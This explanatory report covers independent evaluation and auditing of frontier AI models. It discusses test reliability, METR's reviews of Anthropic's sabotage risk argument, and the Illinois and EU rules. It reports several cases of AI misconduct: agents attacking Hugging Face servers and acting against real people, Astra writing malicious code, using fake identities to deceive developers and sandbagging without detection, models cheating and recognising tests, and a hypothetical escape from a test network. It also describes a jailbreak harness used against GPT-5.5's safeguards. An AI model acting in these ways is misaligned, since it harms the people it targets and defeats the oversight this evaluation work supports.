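Fixed procedures have the advantage in retesting models after they change. Developers learn of changes first and have a reason to call them minor, so a written list of changes that trigger a retest is safer than letting developers decide. Software can rerun many tests cheaply, but expert red-teaming is too slow and expensive to repeat after every update, so evaluators will have to judge which changes warrant it.

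A company's whistleblowing rules or its process for approving releases may stay the same through several models, so audit findings about them can stay valid longer than findings about a single model. The traditional periodic audit therefore suits these rules and processes better than it suits models.

### Few disasters to learn from

Air-crash investigators can trace an accident back to a test that missed the fault, but AI evaluators have very few severe failures to work from. They can estimate how often a test raises a false alarm by running it on models that seem harmless. Without examples of catastrophic models, though, they can't estimate how often the test misses one.

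A clean record is weak evidence of safety. If developers had released 20 comparable models and none had caused a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk per model would still be about 14%. The real risk could be far lower, but 20 releases would be too few to show it.

The record of lesser failures is growing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident from August 2026 in which agents in a cyber evaluation went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. In another of several incidents across the sector, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

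Evaluators can turn such incidents into tests, but the tests may not stay informative for long. OpenAI tempted Astra to cheat on hard problems under conditions like those behind the Hugging Face attack, and the model cheated in 0.0% of cases. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, thought such a sharp fall since GPT-5.6 suggested that OpenAI had patched specific problems without solving the underlying one. When UK AISI built its own simulation of the recent incidents, Astra wrote malicious code and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behavior there may not predict what it would do in reality. The result does show, however, that the 0.0% rate didn't hold even on a fairly similar test.

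Evaluators can also create failures on purpose. In an auditing game, one team prepares models with a hidden problem and another tries to find it. UK AISI used such a game in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. OpenAI similarly pushed Astra to underperform without getting caught, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model remained undetected. This is direct evidence that a detection method can miss sandbagging, although a model following instructions may hide it differently from one acting on its own.

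Procedure and judgement both need feedback to improve, so a lack of failure data is no reason to prefer one over the other. The practice most worth borrowing from other sectors is the routine reporting of accidents and near misses, which would eventually provide some of that data.

### Uses that nobody can list

A laboratory can certify a kettle because it knows roughly how people will use it. But people may use a general-purpose AI model to write a poem, run a company's payroll or search for flaws in a power station's software. Tlaie and Farrell argue that a model's behaviour can vary so much between applications that its "inherent risk" is hard to assess.

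The number of possible setups alone rules out a complete test. If customers can switch each of 20 tools on or off, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Testing them one at a time, for a minute each, would take about two years, even without varying the instructions, data or users.

Protections vary between setups too. OpenAI uses a monitor to check for signs that Astra is acting outside a user's instructions, and can often pause the conversation automatically. For some API requests, the monitor can only send an alert. OpenAI doesn't apply it in the Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. An evaluator who certified "Astra" would therefore have to say which of these setups the certificate covered.

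Tlaie and Farrell think deeper access would help because evaluators could look inside the model for harmful abilities that exist in every application. This could improve evidence about the model itself, but evaluators still couldn't use it to learn how the model will be deployed later, such as when a customer connects it to a hospital's medicine orders next year.

This difference rules out a general safety certificate, but a narrower claim is still possible. For example, an evaluator might test whether a model can approve payments in one company's system without exceeding its authority. Safety cases already work this way. Evaluators need judgement to choose which uses to examine, based on where the greatest harm could occur, but a form is enough for listing the uses they left out. That list should be compulsory, because readers will otherwise assume that the finding covers those uses.

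### A market with a handful of clients

Rules on auditors' independence are designed for auditors that can afford to lose a client. Ethics rules in financial auditing may, for example, bar a firm from earning more than 10% or 15% of its income from one client. A firm that earns all its income from audit clients therefore needs at least ten of them under a 10% limit, or seven under a 15% limit. An evaluator with only five frontier developers as clients could earn at most half its income from them under the 10% limit, or three quarters under the 15% limit. The rest would have to come from governments, donors or other work.

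A large consulting firm would easily meet either limit, so the limits could push AI evaluation away from small specialists and towards firms with many other services to sell to developers. The limits also wouldn't cover the dependence of a nonprofit such as METR, which takes no fees from developers but can't do much of its work without access to their models.

Experts are just as scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, or part of the work goes unexamined. Most people with that knowledge work, or have worked, for the developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would give the evaluators better access to staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

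Fixed fee limits may have to wait until the market is larger. Until then, evaluators could publish the share of their income that comes from each developer, which would let readers see how dependent they are. The shortage of experts is also a reason to use standard procedures and software for routine work.

### Measurements shaped by the industry they measure

Gasser and colleagues think the problem extends beyond any single test. Benchmarks, red teams and audits belong to the same competitive industry as the models, and developers organise their work around doing well on them. Developers then use the scores to guide further training, which makes the models better at the tests without necessarily making them safer. Replacing a benchmark that is no longer useful with a harder one restarts the same process.

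They overstate this when they write that nothing prevents a model from adapting to an evaluation. A developer can't train a model on a private test if it never sees the questions or results. Their description fits a developer's own tests better. For Astra, OpenAI designed many of the tests, set the thresholds and decided which tests to retire. It did disclose some unflattering faults. In one biology test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many would. OpenAI found from transcripts that some earlier versions of the model had worked out that only one would bind, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. Outsiders depended on OpenAI to look for this and publish it.

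Gasser and colleagues recommend using several measures and several evaluators with different incentives. They also want every major evaluation framework to have a sunset clause, so that it expires unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Renewal depends on judgement, and a fixed expiry date is valuable because it forces someone to make that judgement before the test has obviously failed.

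Engineers face this problem too. The Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror, for example, had the wrong shape but passed inspection because the measuring instrument was faulty and nobody had made an effective independent check.

### The case that the basic lessons still transfer

Brundage and colleagues call the challenges of AI auditing substantial but "not unprecedented". Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, penetration testers and product laboratories under controlled terms. Tlaie and Farrell add that EU law gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code, and that outside reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover algorithms and training data. On this view, AI needs new tests but can use existing rules about who does the testing and what they must disclose.

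The principle of evaluator independence transfers well to AI. Evaluation awareness and rapid model updates do not justify letting a developer choose a lenient evaluator. The lack of agreed criteria makes independence more important, because an evaluator who relies on judgement has more room to please a client. Disclosure also transfers well, and readers need more of it when a result depends on the model version, the harness and whether the model recognised the test.

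Repeat checks only partly transfer to AI. They can catch an evaluator who misreports a score or makes a mistake in the setup, as they caught dishonest auditors in Gujarat, but they can't catch a model that recognises the same scenario every time and behaves well in it. To catch such a model, the second evaluator needs to design a different scenario, as UK AISI did with Astra.

Some of the obstacles also arise in other sectors. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full written reasoning of the models it was testing. UK AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. An auditor in any other sector would also object if a client insisted on supplying the measuring equipment.

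## Combining procedures, tests and judgement in one evaluation

An evaluator with two weeks and a small staff has to decide what order to use checklists, benchmarks and experts in, and what to conclude when their results conflict. Some proposals fix the order of the tests, some fix the criteria but leave the methods open, and some start from the claim the evaluation is meant to support.

### Benchmarks first, experts near the threshold

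Benchmarks are easy to rerun and experts are scarce, so the simplest combination is to run automated tests on every model and call in experts when a result comes near a danger threshold. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI's safety policy pairs automated tests that can run at scale with deeper assessments by experts and outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar division for outside evaluators. If a model is far from any threshold, they may only need to check the developer's own work. If it is nearer, they might also test the model with their own methods. When they repeat a developer's tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

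This approach depends on the benchmark score at which the evaluator calls in experts. Suppose the danger threshold is 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and experts are called in only at 60% or above. A model whose true success rate is exactly 60% will score below that nearly half the time by chance. If experts are called in at 50%, such a model will miss expert review only about 2% of the time. The wider margin means more expert work on harmless models, which is probably worthwhile when the potential harm is severe.

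A wider margin doesn't help if the benchmark can't detect the danger. Kumari describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A user can start with an innocent question and reframe it over several messages until the model gives a harmful answer. A model that passes single-prompt tests by a wide margin could still fail in this way.

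Evaluators therefore need some triggers for expert review that don't depend on the benchmark score, such as a new training method or new tools. They could also have experts examine the model in a few randomly chosen risk areas, even after a clean benchmark result. Over several releases, this would show roughly how often the benchmarks miss a problem.

In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outside experts and how deeply to involve them, partly according to how close the model is to a threshold. But a developer usually judges how close the model is from its own tests. If those tests understate the model's ability, the developer may conclude that it doesn't need the outside experts who could have shown that the model was more capable.

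### How much two clean results prove

Suppose that, before any testing, evaluators put the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability at 30%. A model with the capability would still fall short of the benchmark's danger threshold 30% of the time, perhaps because of a poor harness. A model without it would fall short 95% of the time. The new model falls short. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the capability is now

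(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 12%

In the same calculation with 1,000 models, 300 have the capability and 700 don't. The benchmark clears 90 of the capable models and 665 of the others, so about 12% of the 755 cleared models have the capability.

The evaluators then bring in a red team, which also finds nothing. The red team misses a real capability 40% of the time and never reports a false one. If its miss rate is the same for the 90 capable models that the benchmark cleared, it will catch 54 and miss 36. That leaves 36 capable models among the 701 cleared by both, so the chance that the model is capable falls to about 5%.

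But both tests may fail for the same reason. The red team misses 120 of the 300 capable models, and those 120 could include all 90 that the benchmark cleared, for example if those 90 recognise tests and sandbag. The chance would then stay near 12%, however much the second test cost. If the red team caught 27 of the 90, the chance would be about 9%.

An evaluator should choose a second test partly because it can fail in different ways from the first. Two red teams that use the same harness and the same kind of scenario may add less than one red team and one attempt to retrain the model on similar tasks. Retraining makes it harder for a model to hide an ability.

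The objection that a reassuring safety report would look the same if the model were unsafe is mostly wrong in the example with independent failures. A capable model would get two clean results only 12% of the time (0.3 × 0.4), compared with 95% for an incapable one. If the tests fail together, a capable model would get two clean results 30% of the time, so the report is still some evidence of safety. The objection is fully right only when a capable model is as likely to pass as an incapable one, because the probability that the model is capable then stays at its original 30%. Evaluators would be in roughly this position if a model always recognised tests and always sandbagged.

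Whether the objection holds depends on how often the tests miss a real danger. The rates used here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for catastrophic capabilities, though evaluators can roughly estimate them from auditing games. Evaluators who report only that the tests found no danger, with no argument about what the tests would have missed, haven't answered the objection.

Developers can also weaken the evidence by using the same tests to guide training. Suppose a developer tests up to ten versions of a model and releases the first one to get two clean results. If all ten have the same dangerous tendency, and each has an independent 12% chance of passing, at least one will pass 72% of the time. If the versions are safe, at least one will almost always pass. Assuming the same 30% chance of danger before testing, the released model has about a 24% chance of being dangerous,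 compared with 5% for a model tested once. The real effect would probably be smaller, because versions of one model tend to share their strengths and flaws. To limit this problem, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends setting aside some alignment tests that the developer never uses to improve the model.

### Fixed criteria and free methods

Brundage and colleagues would standardise the process of an audit, from scoping and access to analysis and reporting, and set criteria in advance for what counts as enough evidence of safety. The auditor would choose the methods, including how to draw out a model's abilities and how to define success on a particular test. They regard loosely structured red-teaming as essential for finding new kinds of failure, so a standard process has to leave time for it.

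They also want auditors to register their plans in advance, as many scientists do, by writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. This stops auditors who choose their own pass mark from moving it afterwards to suit the client. Auditors can still widen the scope of a registered plan when something unexpected comes up.

Suppose an auditor registers a plan to give a model 60 hacking tasks and to treat success on 12 or more as a warning. On the third day, a tester notices that the model has used a password it found in a log file to leave the test network, which the plan doesn't cover. The auditor should still finish the 60 tasks and report the result against the registered threshold, then investigate the escape and report it separately as an unplanned finding. Readers can then weigh the two results differently, because the auditor chose the first test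 before seeing the data, while the tester came across the escape during testing. Another team could register a test of whether the model does it again.

The auditor will need more time and access to investigate, and the developer may refuse. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick independent mediation for these disputes. They think that if a developer withholds access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about what it is hiding, as financial auditors may do.

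Buck Shlegeris points out that if an assessor marks companies down for secrecy, its scores no longer represent its best estimate of the risk, and people with inside knowledge can dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on safety, initially gave Google a poor security score because the company had disclosed little, and some staff at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. But if the assessor gives its best guess, a company with unusually bad practices does better by hiding them. An assessor could partly avoid these problems by publishing its best estimate and a separate grade for access.

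Brundage and colleagues would also protect the tests. Companies would promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent, and auditors could add distinctive "canary" data to the questions to detect later whether a model had been trained on them. The company could correct factual errors in a draft, and its objections and the auditor's responses would be recorded.

### Four levels of assurance

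An auditor with three weeks of access can't claim as much as one who has spent a year inside the company, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state which of their four AI Assurance Levels it reached. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and all but the first assume new investment.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the audit could still miss | When feasible |
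|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model through an API, its chain of thought, a few internal documents | These tests found no sign of the capability | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, incident records, interviews across the company | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release process | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
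| 3. High | Several years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried hard to evade them | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks didn't know about | Possibly late 2027 |

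At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At level 2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the US and China.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

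METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic had some features of a level 2 audit, such as lasting several months and using extensive internal data and staff interviews. But it focused on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whereas a level 2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

The levels are useful because they discourage auditors from claiming too much. A company can't present "we found nothing in three weeks" as "our model is safe" if the report must state that the audit was level 1. However, the levels mostly describe access, time and method, so a careless auditor with excellent access could still do a poor audit that is rated at a high level.

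They are also better suited to detecting a dishonest company than a deceptive model. A level 4 auditor might be able to prove that the company had hidden no training runs, but inspecting data centres doesn't show what a model would do if it believed nobody was watching. Brundage and colleagues accept that even at level 3, unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques would remain.

### Matching the test to the claim

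OpenAI's guidance from May 2026 bases the test conditions on what the evaluator wants to claim. To claim that a model can or can't do something dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To claim that one model is better than another, the evaluator should test both under the same conditions. To claim that safeguards will withstand an attack, the evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of adversary.

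In UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, experts used OpenAI's Codex to build a custom harness around their jailbreak. The harness stored the wording that had got past the safeguards and reinserted it at each step of a long task. If the testers had only typed prompts by hand, their results would have supported a narrower claim about simple prompting. OpenAI adds that a test can exaggerate the danger if it gives the attacker too large a budget.

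Under the guidance, evaluators must then check samples of the model's work every time for anything that could distort the score. A check of this kind roughly halved METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4. Refusals are one of the easier problems to miss, because a model that declines half the questions on a biology test may get the same score as one that doesn't know the answers. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state how many samples refusals affected.

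OpenAI's guidance doesn't try to settle how third parties should handle the hardest cases, which are evaluations of misalignment and of what a model tends to do unprompted. In a footnote, OpenAI says researchers first need to learn more about how the harness affects those tests. The guidance is therefore most useful for capabilities and safeguards, where evaluators can at least agree on what success would look like. It gives little help with a result like GPT-5.5's, where the model answered honestly but often seemed to know it was being tested.

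The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report sorts outside assessments by their purpose. Some confirm the developer's work, some test the same safety claim by different methods, and some provide expertise the developer lacks.

A developer might claim that its model can't help someone make a biological weapon because it does badly on questions about laboratory protocols. An outsider who reruns the questions can catch a scoring error. A reviewer of the method can ask whether laboratory work is really the main obstacle for an attacker, or whether the questions are too easy or too hard to be informative. Someone who reviews the whole argument can ask whether a low score justifies the conclusion. All three work within the developer's approach. An assessor free to choose the method might find that the model gives excellent advice when shown a photograph of a failed experiment, which the questions didn't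 cover.

The Forum's and OpenAI's documents fit together fairly well, because the Forum helps a developer decide what sort of outsider to hire and OpenAI tells that outsider how to set up the test. They are less compatible with the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, who want access deep enough to satisfy sceptical outsiders, whereas the Forum would give assessors only the minimum information necessary. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, which is a reason to treat "minimum" with some suspicion, but they also have a real interest in keeping model weights and dangerous details from people who don't need them.

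### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage argument

Someone eventually has to weigh all the evidence together. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions, such as undermining safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR reviewed the report in February and March 2026, after reviewing an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025).

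Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR added its own measurements of the model and some outside research. It then rated 15 claims in the argument on whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. This approach resembles the structured professional judgement used to assess offenders.

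METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. In the version it received on 3 March, it found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of the 15 claims, but it rejected none of them and was uncertain about only one.

Anthropic said its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous goals, and METR agreed. Anthropic also said the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, but METR was unsure. METR's doubt matters because a model that hid dangerous goals could get the same reassuring report as a safe one. The chance of this happening corresponds to how often the test misses a real problem in the worked example.

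METR thought Opus 4.6 could probably tell that many of the scenarios were artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and detection methods for the two models. The cheating was minor, but METR took it as a sign that the assessment might have missed other misbehaviour.

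Anthropic's evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was also thin. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. But five of them had first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. METR recommended proper tests to rule out dangerous abilities, and thought such tests were still practical.

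METR based its conclusion partly on evidence from outside the report. In its summary of the review of the February version, METR (2026) says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Using this evidence was sensible, but an evaluator advising on whether to release the model wouldn't have had it. A few weeks without incident is also weak evidence against slow forms of sabotage. If a model had planted a flaw in its successor's training data, people might not notice for months.

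The review improved the argument. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its Claude Code activity, up from 10%.

Readers had to take some of this on trust. Anthropic removed five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had read the passages, thought the redactions reasonable, and said the removed material hadn't much influenced its conclusions. Some of its judgements also relied on private correspondence, including information about how training had changed since Opus 4.5. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though the only change it required was to reword one minor point. METR said it wanted to get rid of such vetoes in future.

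METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic still had a veto but didn't use it.

Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July had been low, but doubted that Anthropic had applied its own early-warning threshold correctly, because it thought the models had plausibly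 already crossed it. The two reviews covered different sections, so comparing them can't establish how much the extra access changed the verdict.

### The Frontier Risk Report and private evidence

In these reviews, METR criticised an argument that Anthropic had written, but for its Frontier Risk Report of February to March 2026, it made its own. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information such as how the companies used them. It studied what the models could do, how they behaved, and how well the companies monitored them. No single kind of evidence would have been enough, because the risk depends on all three.

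METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR did not say that this had happened, or that such a deployment would be large or hard to shut down.

The public can't tell which company each finding concerns. Shlegeris explains that METR deliberately made the companies very hard to compare. A company has less reason to share embarrassing information if the report will rank it below its competitors. METR could still inform readers about the general level of risk without naming companies, but it gave up some of the public pressure on the worst performer.

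Shlegeris also distinguishes a report that states its evidence from one that amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok". Readers of either have to trust that the assessor isn't lying about the facts. When the evidence is private, they also have to trust the assessor's reasoning, because they can't check whether the facts support the conclusion.

These evaluations have to rely on some private evidence, but the amount matters, and METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic relied on a lot. METR found no bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. An outside expert who thinks a chip shortage will soon slow progress can't see whether METR considered this properly. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redaction, but readers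 should give the finding less weight than one whose evidence they can examine.

METR has since listed the evidence it thinks the public needs in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It proposes separate analyses of a developer's internal incidents, of whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and of how much automation is speeding up its research. It also asks whether training might be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, which would make a clean record misleading.

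### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a well-designed evaluation may change nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published policies.

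Casper and colleagues classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. To count, a response had to describe a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly connect it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

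The 86% covers all findings with no documented response, which would include flaws that a company fixed quietly or announced as fixed without crediting the evaluator. The share that companies ignored is probably lower, and could be much lower. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from inaction, and a company that has fixed a serious problem usually has little to lose by saying so.

The study's main figures also don't separate benchmark results from expert findings, so they can't show which are more likely to get a response from developers. Red-teaming may get more responses because it can give the developer a working attack to block. A high benchmark score may show only that the model is good at something dangerous, and the remedy might be an expensive safeguard or a delayed release. But companies may be less willing to discuss a successful attack in public, which would make responses to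 red-teaming look rarer than they are. Someone would need to sort the 179 findings by method and ask the companies about fixes they never announced before an evaluator could use this evidence to choose between another benchmark and another week of red-teaming.

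## How laws, contracts and payment limit evaluators' discretion

Developers have mostly been free to choose whether to let outsiders test their models, on what terms, and what to do about the findings. Illinois and the European Union now have rules that limit this freedom and also determine which questions an outsider gets to answer.

### Illinois and the audit of compliance

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for these developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

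The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Social harms such as emotional dependence therefore mostly fall outside the audit.

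The auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which requires the developer to write a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how to test for them.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous in biology only if it can design and produce a new pathogen without human help. That threshold is too high, because a model could greatly help a trained attacker long before reaching it. The developer tests its model, finds that it is below the threshold and publishes the result. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance, and the developer does well on all three points.

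An auditor can criticise the threshold in a few ways. The same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if the developer claimed that its threshold would catch any model useful to an attacker, the auditor could report the claim as misleading. However, the Act exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Nothing in the Act forbids further criticism, but the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

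A compliance audit can still produce important findings. For example, METR doubted that Anthropic had correctly applied its own early-warning threshold for automated research. An Illinois auditor could report a misapplied threshold as a failure to follow the company's framework.

The penalties give developers a reason to promise little. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, but the Act sets no fine for a weak framework. A promise to "conduct appropriate tests" is easier to keep than a promise to "give outside evaluators 20 business days". Publication gives developers a reason to promise more, because critics can compare one company's framework with another's. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2%.

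The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted documents, but the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The Act doesn't mention access to the model itself. The developer decides what to redact from the published report and must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows.

The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing has no equivalent of the standards that financial auditors use. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than half of the documents it covered did not specify the auditor's role, and attributes this to a probable lack of enforceable standards. Unless someone writes such standards before 2028, Illinois auditors will have wide discretion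 over their methods, though very little over the pass mark.

Developers could eventually comply with the Illinois law by following federal rules instead, if those rules include equivalent audits and Illinois officials designate them. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major plans to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer, but none had become law.

### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

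NPR reported in September that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Companies can comply with the Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which is stricter. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, signatories must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before its release in the EU, and must repeat that assessment after certain material changes.

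The Code allows two exceptions, neither of which covers a tight release schedule. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases it has to justify the omission to the EU's AI Office.

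The first exception could cover many releases. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls it broad and gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the others in similar ways, it may not need outside evaluators for the smaller ones. To skip outside evaluation under this exception, the developer must itself run lightweight benchmarks and check that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also know of no other important difference between the two models.

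When the Code requires outside evaluators, it gives them more discretion than the Illinois Act does. Evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a signatory can't rely on a fixed benchmark suite alone. Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and computing power, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

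But the EU's Code doesn't require an outsider to judge the developer's framework either. At least once a year, the developer must itself assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it. Illinois requires an outsider, but mainly to check whether the developer has followed its framework. The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework, so its staff could challenge a weak one.

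### What "appropriate" access means

Under the Code, appropriate measures may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code doesn't specify what these mean for an evaluator's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an access level for each phrase. It treats access to the model, information about it and time separately, since an evaluator may get plenty of one and little of another.

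| Level | Access and information | Matching phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Best practice | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | The state of the art | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

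These levels describe what the evaluator receives, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

Suppose a model does badly on 200 questions about viruses. An evaluator with AL1 access may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is hiding it, but one with AL3 access could retrain the model on similar questions and see whether its score jumps. Greater access can also correct an exaggerated result, because evaluators who know more about the model and have time to rerun tests are less likely to mistake a fault in the test for a dangerous ability.

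Deeper access creates risks for the developer. An evaluator could use the probabilities a model assigns to each word to work out details of its architecture, and someone who tests several companies' models might carry know-how from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms can probably manage these risks, as they do in other industries.

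Their match between the levels and the Code is an interpretation that the AI Office may not share. If it did, AL2 would probably become the normal minimum, because the Code's opening principles state that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art. For now, the developer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. Its report to the AI Office must describe the access it gave, which at least lets officials compare developers.

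### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in which the companies pledged, among other steps, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. President Trump unveiled the document after meeting AI leaders, and NPR reports that it was a sign the government would not impose regulation for now.

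The word "or" matters because an auditor and an evaluator do different jobs. One company could honour the pledge by paying an accounting firm to read its policies once a year, and another by letting specialists attack its monitoring for three weeks. The quoted wording doesn't show which the companies meant, and because the pledge is voluntary, outsiders can't enforce the more demanding reading.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training and talk to staff directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators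 should see or how they should report.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An agent could also cause harm inside a company long before its public release. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is correct.

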